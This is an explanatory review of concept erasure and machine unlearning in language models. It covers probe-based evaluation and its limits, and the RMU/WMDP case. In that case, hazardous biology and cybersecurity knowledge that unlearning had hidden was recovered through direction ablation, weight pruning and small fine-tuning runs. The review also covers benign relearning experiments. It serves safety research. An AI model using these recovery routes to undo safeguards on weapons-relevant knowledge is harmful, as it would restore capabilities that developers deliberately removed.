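HSIC is a measure of dependence that, for suitable kernels, is zero only if z and c are independent. The decoder is given the concept directly, so z doesn't need to carry it and can use its capacity for everything else. Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and z is exactly independent of c, then z contains no information about the concept and as much as possible about x. They assume that the rest of the content is independent of the concept, and they don't show that training achieves either perfect reconstruction or exact independence.

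These methods can be compared on biographies encoded by BERT, with the aim of hiding gender while keeping profession. Always guessing the more common gender gives an accuracy of about 54%.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
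| LEOPARD after LEACE, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator, no profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

Every method loses some profession information when it reduces gender accuracy to near chance, but newer methods lose considerably less. The two sets of measurements are not strictly comparable. Simai and colleagues tried to recover gender from the activations using an MLP with five hidden layers, and reported the highest accuracy from three training runs. They argue that the smaller probes common in earlier work underestimate how much gender information remains.

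One nonlinear probe may recover a concept that another misses. Simai and colleagues tried to hide the dialect of tweets in a benchmark that uses dialect as a stand-in for race. A four-layer MLP predicted dialect from the resulting representations with 52.9% accuracy, close to the 50.1% from always guessing the majority class, but a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3% on the same representations.

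They also tested for dependence without a probe. The test detected none in 20 separate samples of 1,000 tweets. With 5,000 tweets per sample, it detected dependence in 13 of the 20, when about one false alarm would be expected. Even this eraser left a weak trace of the concept, which the test could detect only in the larger samples.

### Finding a concept or computing it

A serious objection to all these recoveries is that an erased activation may still encode its text in great detail, and a strong probe could work out the concept from those details by itself. For example, if a biography mentions a women's college, a probe given enough labelled examples could learn that the college's graduates are women, even if the language model had never represented that connection. The probe's accuracy would then reflect what it had learned, and the activation would have supplied only the name of the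 college.

Information theory makes the objection more general. Let T be the text, H = g(T) the activation that the model computes from it, and C the concept. Computing H cannot add information about C, so

I(H; C) ≤ I(T; C).

If different texts always produce different activations, one can in principle reconstruct the text from H, and the two sides are equal. An ideal probe would then do equally well on a trained network, on a network with random weights that also kept all texts distinct, and on the text itself, so its accuracy would depend on the texts and not on how the model represents them.

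The same argument limits what researchers can claim about an eraser whose edit is invertible. Simai and colleagues showed this with MiMiC, which edits activations so that two groups have the same means and covariances. Using the original activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, newly trained probes distinguished toxic from non-toxic prompts with 86.8% accuracy. MiMiC reduced this to 71.3%. When the researchers inverted the edit and trained probes on the result, accuracy returned to 84.9%. Most of the information that had seemed lost was still in the edited activations, in a form that the earlier probes couldn't use well.

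Researchers have proposed two ways to separate the probe's contribution from the activation's. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019. In a control task for words, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can only predict the labels by memorising them. If a probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, its capacity to memorise may explain most of its success. Memorisation is a much weaker explanation if the probe scores only 60% on the random labels. The control doesn't rule out a probe that learns a genuine rule, such as the one about the women's college.

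Description-length probing measures how much effort it takes to extract the concept. A hypothetical sender and receiver both have the activations, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. They train a probe on the first block of labels and use its predictions to compress the next, then retrain on both blocks and continue. A label to which the probe assigned probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. The total is small when the concept is easy to read, because the probe predicts well after a few examples. A complicated rule takes many examples to learn, so the early blocks require more bits.

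A probe's final accuracy and the effort needed to reach it can rank erasure methods differently. On the BERT biographies, Saillenfest and Lemberger measured effort as description length, which for gender was 2.7 kilobits before erasure. It rose to 193.5 with the 50-dimensional version of LEOPARD and to 236.9 with FaRM, an earlier nonlinear eraser, so FaRM hid gender better by this measure. But a probe's accuracy was 58.8% after FaRM and only 54.1% after LEOPARD. Perhaps FaRM left more information about gender in place but made it harder to learn.

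How much the objection matters depends on what the eraser is meant to achieve. If it is meant to stop anyone from predicting gender from the erased activations, a probe that predicts gender on unseen biographies shows that the eraser failed. This holds however much of the computation happens in the probe, because anyone with the activations and some labels could train the same probe. But a strong probe is poor evidence that the model itself represents gender.

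In experiments by Avitan and colleagues, the same type of MLP detected a large leak after LEACE and almost none after the strongest version of MANCE. Because the texts and the probe's capacity were the same, the difference has to come from the activations.

The objection is weaker when the input doesn't contain the answer. A biography usually reveals its subject's gender, but a question about when the World Health Organization was founded doesn't reveal the year. If a probe gives the correct year for many such questions outside its training data, and the years can't be guessed, it must be getting them from the model. When a decoder trained on an unlearned language model does this, the result is evidence that the knowledge survived.

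### Readable information and used information

A probe can read information that the model never uses. To test whether the model depends on that information, researchers often use direction ablation, which means deleting the direction that a linear probe found and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that direction ablation can fail to remove the information.

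Jiang trained small networks on tasks whose correct internal state is known at every step. These included Parity, which requires tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far, and a task that requires tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After fitting a linear probe, Jiang deleted its direction from the activations, as a single round of INLP does, and trained a second linear probe on the result. On the bracket task, probe accuracy at the first layer of a transformer was 1.000 before and after the deletion. On Parity, accuracy at the last layer of a Mamba network, which uses a recurrent state instead of attention, was 0.987 before and 0.988 after.

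Deleting the direction nevertheless reduced the transformer's accuracy on the bracket task by close to a third, even though the new probe read the nesting depth as well as the first had. This can happen when a value is stored more than once. For example, an activation might store a value y twice, as (y, y), with the first probe reading the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can recover y perfectly. The model fails if its later layers rely on the first copy, but is unaffected if they rely on the second. Neither outcome shows whether the model needs y, because y is still in the activation.

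To test this properly, Jiang ran INLP until no linear probe beat chance or it had removed 100 directions, and compared the damage with that from deleting random subspaces of the same size. On Parity and a second task that required tracking permutations, deleting single directions had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the larger subspaces removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while the random deletions removed at most 3.9%. The models did depend on the information, although deleting single directions had not shown this. Some erasures were incomplete, because in several networks a new probe still scored above chance at the 100-direction limit.

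After INLP removed 23 directions from the last layer of one Mamba network, a new linear probe could read parity with only 51.4% accuracy, where chance is 50%, but the network solved the task as well as before. Parity had presumably survived in a nonlinear form that the network could still use. If a linear probe can't find a concept, that therefore doesn't show that the model can no longer use it, let alone that a nonlinear probe couldn't find it.

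Even a complete nonlinear erasure would be hard to verify with probes. Jiang cites earlier work in which kernel-based erasure blocked one nonlinear adversary but didn't protect against another.

### What perfect erasure must cost

The erasers in the table lose some accuracy on profession when they hide gender. Better methods could reduce this loss, but part of it is unavoidable if gender and profession are correlated.

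*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the most information that any eraser can keep. The paper writes X for the original activation, A for the concept and Z for the erased activation, and calls erasure perfect if I(Z; A) = 0. Because the eraser sees only X, Z can depend on A only through X. It follows that

I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X|A) = I(Z; X|A) ≤ H(X|A),

where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about the activation that remains once the concept is known.

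The paper assumes that the activations X take finitely many values and that each value determines the concept A. H(X|A) then equals H(X) − H(A). For a concept with two equally common values, the unavoidable loss is only one bit.

In the paper's example, men have activations x₁ or x₂ and women x₃ or x₄, all equally common. An eraser can map x₁ and x₃ to one output and x₂ and x₄ to another. The output then reveals nothing about gender but keeps one of the original two bits of information. This works because each activation in one group can be paired with one that is equally likely in the other. If 90% of the women had activation x₃, the same map would leak information about gender. For such cases, the paper constructs an eraser that chooses some of its outputs at random. It still erases perfectly in theory but keeps less information than the bound allows. With real activations, researchers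 also have to estimate the distributions from a finite sample, which weakens the guarantee.

Losing one bit sounds harmless, but it may be a bit that somebody needs. Let Y be useful content, such as profession. The same reasoning gives

I(Z; Y) ≤ H(Y|A) = H(Y) − I(Y; A),

so perfect erasure forfeits at least the information that profession and gender share. Imagine equal numbers of men and women, all of them nurses or surgeons, with 90% of the women and 10% of the men working as nurses. A classifier that uses perfectly erased activations has to call the same proportion of men and women nurses. If it calls half of each group nurses, it wrongly labels at least 40% of the women as surgeons and at least 40% of the men as nurses. No other proportion does better, so its accuracy can't exceed 60%, even if the original activations identified every profession correctly.

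Simai and colleagues used synthetic data with three useful coordinates and correlated one of them with the concept at increasing strengths. Their autoencoder kept recovery of the concept near chance at every strength. The two unrelated coordinates remained almost perfectly recoverable. The correlated one became gradually harder to recover as the correlation grew, though most of it could still be recovered at moderate levels.

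In the toxicity experiment, a prompt's topic alone was enough to predict whether the prompt was toxic with 71.4% accuracy, where chance was 50%. No eraser could therefore reduce every toxicity probe to chance while leaving the topic fully readable.

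## A case in detail: scrambled activations that passed the probes

Concept erasers edit a model's activations but not its weights. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark, changes the weights, but only to scramble the activations. Linear probes then detected almost none of the hazardous knowledge at any layer. Within the same year, other researchers recovered most or all of it, in one case without changing any weights.

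### Two loss terms

RMU was designed for companies that let people use a model over the internet but keep its weights private. Before deploying the model, such a company would fine-tune it to lose knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The forget set for biology consists of research papers, and the one for cybersecurity consists of passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. RMU does not train on the benchmark's own questions, although the question writers drew on the same biology papers.

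The first loss term applies to the forget set:

L_forget = E[(1/n) Σ_t ‖M(t) − c·u‖²].

M(t) is the activation for token t at one chosen layer, and n is the number of tokens in the text. The vector u is a unit vector in a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets the length of the target vector, c·u. The loss is smallest when every token of every hazardous text produces the activation c·u.

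The second term applies to the retain set:

L_retain = E[(1/n) Σ_t ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²].

Here M₀(t) is the original model's activation for the same token, so this term penalises any change on harmless text. Training minimises a weighted sum, L_forget + α · L_retain. The retain set is ordinary Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, because similar texts could teach the model the unlearned material again.

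Neither term of the loss refers to a fact or an answer. Zephyr-7B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. The loss depends only on the activations at layer 7, and training changes only the feed-forward sublayers of layers 5, 6 and 7. The other 29 layers, which do most of the computation that turns a question into an answer, keep their original weights.

According to Łucki and colleagues, an RMU model is very sensitive to keywords, and once a hazardous concept appears in a text, the model distorts the activations of all later tokens.

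### From CUT to RMU

The first version of the WMDP paper described a different method, called CUT. It pushed activations on hazardous text in a direction derived from concepts, to make the model process the subject as a novice would. After further experiments, Li and colleagues concluded that the scores fell because the activations became longer, which made them hard for later layers to process, and not because of the direction. RMU therefore uses a random direction with a target of the same length, and it performs as well as CUT.

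If the novice direction had been essential, one could have argued that the model had in some sense become ignorant of the subject. That argument is much harder to make when the method uses a random vector. The scores and probe results below are for RMU, but the paper's relearning experiment used the initial method.

### Near-chance scores and near-chance probes

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models and measured their general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Guessing scores 25% on both MMLU and WMDP.

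| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | WMDP cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

RMU did much better than three older unlearning methods tested on Zephyr-7B. The most effective of these on biology left the score at 43.8% and reduced MMLU to 51.2%. RMU lowered accuracy about equally on the public biology questions and on 122 others that the researchers had considered too sensitive to publish.

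The damage to neighbouring subjects was less even. Zephyr-7B lost only about five points on the college biology part of MMLU, but its score fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on virology, which is chance level, and from 65% to 45% on computer security. These are introductory questions that the method was supposed to leave alone. A mechanism that responds to the topic of a text rather than to particular facts would produce this pattern.

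These scores cover the main risk when a user sees only a model's outputs. But Li and colleagues recognised that a model may contain knowledge that its outputs don't reveal, so at every layer they also trained a linear probe to choose among the four answers to each question. They trained the probes on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. In both subjects and for both model sizes they examined, the probes scored only slightly above chance. The researchers took this as a sign that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially" but prevents the model from recalling it.

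The probes alone would have been fairly weak evidence. They were trained on half of the biology questions, about 636, while an activation in Zephyr-7B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe could fit its training questions perfectly without learning anything that carries over to new ones. But other inspections gave the same result. The logit lens can't overfit, because it needs no training. When Łucki and colleagues applied it to the original Zephyr-7B, they could read off correct answers from layer 19. After RMU, its accuracy stayed close to chance throughout the network.

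Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, trained linear probes on each layer of the original model and of several unlearned versions. They also found no meaningful information after RMU and described its removal of knowledge as robust.

Their output measurements gave some reason for doubt. Only 40% of the RMU model's answers were one of the four letters, and about 40% of those were correct. The researchers scored all other answers as guesses, at 25%. The overall score was therefore about 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%, which is near chance even though the model did clearly better than chance when it answered with a letter. Perhaps the scrambling was weaker on those questions.

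### Deleting the added direction

If RMU adds roughly the same vector to the activations on every hazardous text, direction ablation should reveal any knowledge that remains. Two researchers tried this in an informal study a few months after the paper appeared. They ran the original and unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on the same hazardous texts and took the difference between the two models' average activations, which gave one direction for biology and another for cybersecurity.

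The unlearned model's activations became abruptly longer just after layer 7, where RMU had trained the model to scramble them. When the researchers projected both directions out of the activations throughout the network, the activations returned to roughly the length and orientation they had in the original model. The unlearned model, which had answered hazardous questions with gibberish, now wrote coherent sentences. On WMDP, the ablation closed about 71% of the gap between the unlearned and original models in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity.

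Łucki and colleagues improved on this by calculating a separate direction for each layer. Biology accuracy rose from 29.9% to 64.7%, whereas they reported 54.2% after ablating a single direction across all layers. The original model scored 64.4%, and the 0.3-point difference is within the sampling error of about 1.3 points for 1,273 questions. Cybersecurity accuracy rose from 27.7% to 41.6%, close to the original 42.6%. MMLU hardly changed.

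Ablation does not change the weights, and it deletes the same directions for every question, so it can't give the model the information that the answer to a particular question is B. The knowledge behind the recovered answers must already have been in the unlearned model.

The researchers had used the original model's activations to calculate the directions, so that model might have contributed to the recovery. To check, they repeated the experiment without it, comparing the unlearned model's activations on hazardous and harmless text. Biology accuracy then reached 52.5% or 54.6%, depending on the harmless text, which is about ten points lower than before but still far above the 29.9% without ablation.

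The location of the damage also fits the design of RMU. With directions calculated from both models, ablation at only layers 5, 6 and 7 recovered all the lost accuracy. Ablation at layer 7 alone brought accuracy to 56.7%.

Łucki and colleagues had less success when they ablated the first principal component, the direction along which a set of activations varies most. This raised biology accuracy to 53.7% when they presented the questions in the model's chat format, but only to 34.1% when they didn't. Someone who had tested only without the chat format would have found little sign of surviving knowledge.

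### Pruning, fine-tuning and two other methods

Łucki and colleagues tested two further ways of recovering knowledge. For comparison, they also applied all their recovery methods to models trained with two other methods. One was negative preference optimisation (NPO) with an added retain term. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of safety training that teaches a model to prefer a refusal to a hazardous answer. DPO isn't meant to remove knowledge, so its results show how these tests turn out when knowledge is only suppressed.

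The table gives accuracy on the biology questions. The original model scored 64.4%.

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Ablation, one direction per layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Pruning | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

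Pruning means setting selected weights to zero. The researchers identified 0.9% of the RMU model's weights as responsible for its poor performance on hazardous questions. Pruning them raised biology accuracy by 24 points and brought cybersecurity accuracy to 41.8%. Like ablation, pruning only removes parts of the model's computation, so it can't have supplied the missing biology knowledge.

Fine-tuning can add knowledge, and the five forget-set examples contain some of the material that RMU was supposed to remove, but they restored only slightly more of the RMU model's accuracy than the ten harmless examples did. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered completely.

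A few harmless texts may have such a large effect because RMU protects only text that resembles Wikipedia from scrambling. If ordinary biology papers also trigger some scrambling, fine-tuning on them trains the model to reduce it, and the same change would reduce the scrambling on hazardous text. This is a guess, although the lower scores on virology and college biology are consistent with it.

In every recovery test, the RMU model regained more accuracy than the other two models, including the one trained only to refuse. Yet by the logit lens, RMU appears to remove the most knowledge of the three methods and DPO the least. Someone who chose a method by looking for traces in the activations would therefore have picked the one that was easiest to undo.

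NPO was the hardest to reverse, which Łucki and colleagues interpret as a sign of deeper unlearning. It also did more damage, lowering the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, and in cybersecurity it never brought the model as close to chance as RMU did. Part of its resistance to ablation may come from general damage to the model. When the researchers ablated every layer of the cybersecurity version, its MMLU score fell to 25.6%, so that test could not show whether the knowledge was still there.

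### Why the probes found nothing

The probes probably found nothing because the scrambling stopped the model from computing the answer. If the model had computed it, adding a fixed vector alone would not have hidden it from a linear probe, because the probe can give that vector's direction no weight.

In the hypothetical network that stores the founding year of the World Health Organization, suppose an activation h of length 1 encodes the question, and a neuron in layer 15 retrieves the year whenever its input has a component of at least 0.5 along h. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each sublayer uses it, so suppose also that this one rescales it to length 1. In the original model, the neuron receives h itself, so it fires and adds the year to the stream.

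If an earlier layer adds a vector of length 20 at right angles to h, the sum has length √(1² + 20²) ≈ 20.02. After rescaling, its component along h is only 1/20.02 ≈ 0.05, which is far too small for the neuron to fire, so the year never enters the residual stream. A probe could still detect the question's topic by excluding the added direction, but it could not detect the year. Projecting out the added direction leaves h, and the neuron then fires as before, using weights that unlearning never changed.

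The results for Zephyr-7B are consistent with this. The lens reads correct answers from layer 19 of the original model, well after the layers that RMU edits. Layers 0 to 4 come before the edit and compute the same activations in both models, so probes there provide no evidence about unlearning. The layers from 8 onwards have their original weights but receive scrambled input, and they produce the right answers again when ablation cleans it up. The edited layers must therefore have left the content of the question largely intact in other directions, even though erasing it would have minimized the forget loss.

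This differs from the failures of linear concept erasure. After LEACE, the concept was still in the activations, and a nonlinear probe could find it. If the explanation above is right, a stronger probe would not have helped much with RMU, because the answer was not in the activations in any form. The probes' result was probably correct for the activations, but the knowledge was still in the weights.

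### Evidence of a deeper effect

Ablating a single direction for each subject left 29% of the biology gap and more than half of the cybersecurity gap. The two researchers who ran the informal study therefore suggested that RMU floods the activations with noise, which ablation can undo, but may also make some knowledge inaccessible in a way ablation can't reverse.

To explain the second effect, they proposed that RMU changes what certain feed-forward neurons in the edited layers add to the residual stream, but not when those neurons fire. A neuron that used to contribute something useful on hazardous text would now contribute noise. Ablation would remove the noise but couldn't restore the earlier contribution, because training would have overwritten the weights that produced it. Preliminary experiments to test this were inconclusive.

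The later results of Łucki and colleagues weaken the case considerably. Ablating a separate direction for each layer closed the whole biology gap and about 93% of the cybersecurity gap. So much of what the first study attributed to a deeper effect was probably noise that its directions had missed. They could have missed it because the edited layers need not all add noise along exactly the same line, and because an average direction measured across two models is only an estimate.

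Some knowledge may still have been lost. Multiple-choice accuracy can recover fully if other parts of the network store the same facts, or if rough information about the subject is enough to rule out the wrong options. In the informal study, the ablated model's written answers were coherent but seemed to differ from the original model's. However, that study used the less complete form of ablation and did not measure how often the written answers were correct.

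### The reply from the WMDP authors

In a public reply to the informal study, a WMDP co-author pointed out that their work had assumed a different kind of attacker. In that setting, a company keeps the weights and users see only outputs. Users may also be able to fine-tune the model through the company's service, but the company can apply unlearning after that, immediately before deploying the model. Nobody outside the company could then ablate a direction or fine-tune the unlearned weights.

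This is a fair defence of RMU as a safeguard. Under those conditions a developer mainly needs the output claim to hold, and RMU's scores supported it for multiple-choice questions. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed more access than RMU was designed to withstand. Under their stricter standard, unlearning fails if anyone can restore substantial accuracy without updating the weights or by training on data largely unrelated to the removed knowledge. This standard matters for models whose weights anyone can download and edit, such as the unlearned Zephyr-7B they tested.

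The defence does not justify the conclusion drawn from the probes. A user who sees only outputs can't train a probe on activations, so the probes were irrelevant to that threat. Li and colleagues had introduced them to test whether the knowledge had been fully removed from the model itself.

Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues wrote more cautiously that, because training edited only three layers, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They recommended unlearning for open models too, as a way to make misuse harder for people who don't train the model further, but said that it did not solve the problem of relearning. The author who replied to the informal study wondered whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal.

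An appendix to the WMDP paper had already reported a recovery. Li and colleagues used the initial version of their method to unlearn cybersecurity in Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B was made. They then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set until its loss levelled off, and its performance on the WMDP questions returned. They concluded that the method could not protect open models. But the model could have relearned the material from the forget set, so the experiment could not show whether the knowledge had survived in the weights. For this reason, Deeb and Roger later tested for facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

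## Fine-tuning as a test of whether knowledge is still there

If an unlearned model regains its knowledge after fine-tuning, as Mistral-7B did, the knowledge may have been in the weights all along, or the fine-tuning data may have taught it again. Some earlier relearning tests used speed to distinguish these cases, on the assumption that a model that regained its knowledge within a few training steps had never lost it. Deeb and Roger point out that this measure lacks a baseline, since nobody knows how many steps a model would need if the knowledge really were gone. Some developers also train models to make later fine-tuning slow, so slow recovery in those models is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

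Later designs instead control what the fine-tuning data contains. If the answers can't come from that data, they must come from the weights. The designs differ in how well they rule out the data as a source.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger start with facts that are independent of one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone guess that Pac-Man came out in 1980. They randomly split the facts into a retraining set T and a validation set V, and apply an unlearning method to both. They then fine-tune the unlearned model on T alone and measure its accuracy on V.

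Retraining on T may help recover the answers to V, even though T doesn't contain them. If unlearning trained the model to withhold or garble facts of this kind in general, training it to answer T should weaken that tendency for V too. Unlearning uses plain sentences, while retraining and testing use four-option multiple-choice questions, so the test also catches methods that suppress only one way of stating a fact.

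They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Facts | Where the model learned them | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Years of major 20th-century events | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
| MMLU | Questions from five groups of subjects, four for T and one for V | Pretraining | Five other groups of subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
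| Random Birthdays | Invented people with random birth years | Fine-tuning before the experiment | Some of the MMLU subjects |

Each dataset has five parts of 157 questions. Four parts (628 questions) form T, and the fifth forms V. The original WMDP was unsuitable because many of its questions test a skill or rely on the same piece of information as another question. Strict automatic filtering reduced its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785, though most of the discarded questions were acceptable.

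Deeb and Roger summarise the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T).

The original model goes through the same retraining because practice on 628 multiple-choice questions may improve any model's handling of the format. If the original model then scores 75% on V and the unlearned model scores 66%, the recovery rate is 66/75, or 88%.

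The formula counts lucky guesses as recovered knowledge. A model that knew nothing about V would score about 25%, so its recovery rate in this example would be 25/75, or 33%. Subtracting the guessing level from both scores gives the unlearned model a recovery rate of (66 − 25)/(75 − 25), or 82%. This correction lowers low rates much more than high ones.

The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which makes the forget-set text less likely while training normally on the retain set. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. For the three datasets of pretrained knowledge, the recovery rate was at least 88%.

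On the Years dataset, accuracy on V after retraining remained high even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%. This suggests that the need to protect the model's other abilities was not the only reason unlearning failed.

### Invented birthdays

For pretrained facts, the independence of T and V has to be judged without a direct test, because no version of Llama 3 without those facts was available for comparison. For Random Birthdays, Deeb and Roger tested it directly by retraining a model on T that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%. Guessing gives 25% on average, with a standard error of about 3.5 points on 157 questions. Since 31.2% was the highest score they obtained, the excess may be luck.

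When they taught the model the birthdays and then applied unlearning, the recovery rate was again high for RMU, but it was below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. Guessing alone would give a recovery rate between 25% and 33% if the original model scored between 75% and 100%, so little or no detectable knowledge remained after the latter two methods.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, and that this makes them easier to remove, but they have only one dataset of fine-tuned facts. If they are right, benchmarks with invented facts, such as TOFU, make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining, which is what developers usually want to remove.

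Leaks from T to V can't explain the result for RMU, which failed even on the birthdays, the only dataset whose independence the researchers had checked directly. The other two methods passed on the birthdays, so leaks might have inflated the recovery rates on the other datasets. But to explain those two methods' results, a leak would have to supply nearly everything the original model knew about V, and it's hard to see how the date of one event could reveal so much about the date of another.

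Deeb and Roger also checked that their test detects knowledge that is certainly present. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then froze those layers and applied gradient difference, an unlearning method, to the second half, so the birthdays must still have been in the first half. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so the model had to learn to hide the birthdays of particular people. After unlearning, accuracy was 35% on the targeted birthdays and 82% on the others. Retraining on T raised accuracy on the targeted birthdays to 83%.

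Small flaws in the data can change the outcome. In an early version of Random Birthdays, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining recovered the information. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the recovery mostly disappeared for two unlearning methods, gradient difference and training on wrong answers. They don't explain why a few duplicates mattered so much.

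The test can also miss surviving knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, fine-tuning on T would undo the hiding only for T.

### Text that leaves out the answer

A few months before this test appeared, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) had shown in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that an unlearned model can regain knowledge when fine-tuned on text that doesn't contain it. They called this benign relearning. Their text was usually about the same subject as the forgotten material, but they removed the answers to the test questions.

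In one experiment, Hu and colleagues used Phi-1.5, a small language model, and ten invented authors from the TOFU dataset. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on text that mentioned only one book by each author, then tested it on the others. For one author, the text mentioned "Promise by the Seine", and the missing title was "Le Petit Sultan". The original model gave that title, the unlearned model gave "Tensor Law", and the fine-tuned model gave the correct title again. As a control, they used the same text to fine-tune a version of Phi-1.5 that had never learned about these authors. It didn't produce any of the missing titles.

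Another experiment used the Harry Potter books. The researchers deleted every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the fine-tuning text, then asked questions whose answer was Hermione Granger. The unlearned model answered "Emily" to one of them. After some fine-tuning it answered correctly, but after four times as much it answered "Dolores Umbridge". In both experiments, more than 70% of recovery attempts succeeded when the unlearning had been light. Recovery became harder as unlearning continued, and too much fine-tuning also reduced it. A test at only one point in the fine-tuning may therefore miss knowledge that an earlier test would have found.

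To explain the effect, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of common names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark". After unlearning, the model no longer produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on the lists cut off at "Anthony", so the fine-tuning data did not include "Mark". After the longest fine-tuning, the model produced the pair in all tests if the original lists had contained it seven times, in 23% of tests if they had contained it three times, and in none if they had contained it once. They concluded that unlearning had made each name less likely without breaking the association between them, so restoring one could restore the other.

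Hu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on general background text on 15 of the WMDP questions, after checking that the text contained no direct answers. They asked the models 70 questions without the answer options and had GPT-4 grade the responses from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B scored 5.92. Unlearning with NPO, restricted to a small set of added weights, lowered the score to 1, and fine-tuning raised it to 5.08.

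Another experiment varied the text used to fine-tune a model that had undergone gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the forget-set text less likely. The model's multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP was 24.7% without fine-tuning, 25.1% after fine-tuning on gibberish, 43.8% after relevant text in German and 47.8% after relevant text in English. Changing the weights was therefore not enough by itself to raise the score in this case. But the experiments that tested whether the fine-tuning text alone could teach a model the answers covered only TOFU, Harry Potter and the name lists. General biology could help a model work out some WMDP answers, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the missing book titles.

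### Shared topic or shared phrasing

The results with German, English and gibberish suggest that fine-tuning recovers knowledge best when its text is about the forgotten subject. BLUR, a later benchmark by several of the same researchers, supported this by comparing relearning texts of high, medium and low relevance. The most relevant texts restored the most knowledge.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that BLUR's comparison of fine-tuning texts was unfair. The texts differed in length, so a fixed number of passes through each gave some models more training than others. BLUR also measured recovery at only one point, although recovery rises and falls during training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every model the same number of training steps and recorded its best score, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions,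 even meaningless Latin filler restored about as much as text about the books.

They propose that syntax matters more than topic. They measure the similarity of two strings by counting the fewest single-character edits that turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer string, and subtracting the result from 1. If we ignore the capital letter, "Born in 1965" and "born in 1936" differ by two edits out of twelve characters, so their similarity is about 0.83.

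The main experiment again used ten invented authors from TOFU. Each test question gave details such as an author's place and date of birth and asked for the author's full name. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as what awards they had won. The other contained requests for the full names of different authors. Average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second.

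After all three unlearning methods, fine-tuning on questions about different authors restored the forgotten names more effectively than fine-tuning on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about different authors brought names back within a few updates, while those about the same authors brought back none, even though they contain the authors' names. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned a reference model, retrained without the ten authors, on each set, and it never gave a correct name.

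Yoon and colleagues explain the result by splitting the answers into the recurring phrase ("The full name of the author is") and the name itself. During unlearning, the ratio

L_phrase / L_name

rose steadily, where each L is the model's average loss on those tokens. Training had made the phrase harder to produce to a greater extent than the name. Practice with the same phrase about other people then made it available again, and the forgotten name followed. This resembles the way "Anthony" brought back "Mark".

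The name-list experiment already contained a hint of the same effect. Fine-tuning on lists of women's names, which never mentioned Anthony, restored the pair in 20% of tests. Fine-tuning on Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored it in only 9%, the same rate as fine-tuning on gibberish.

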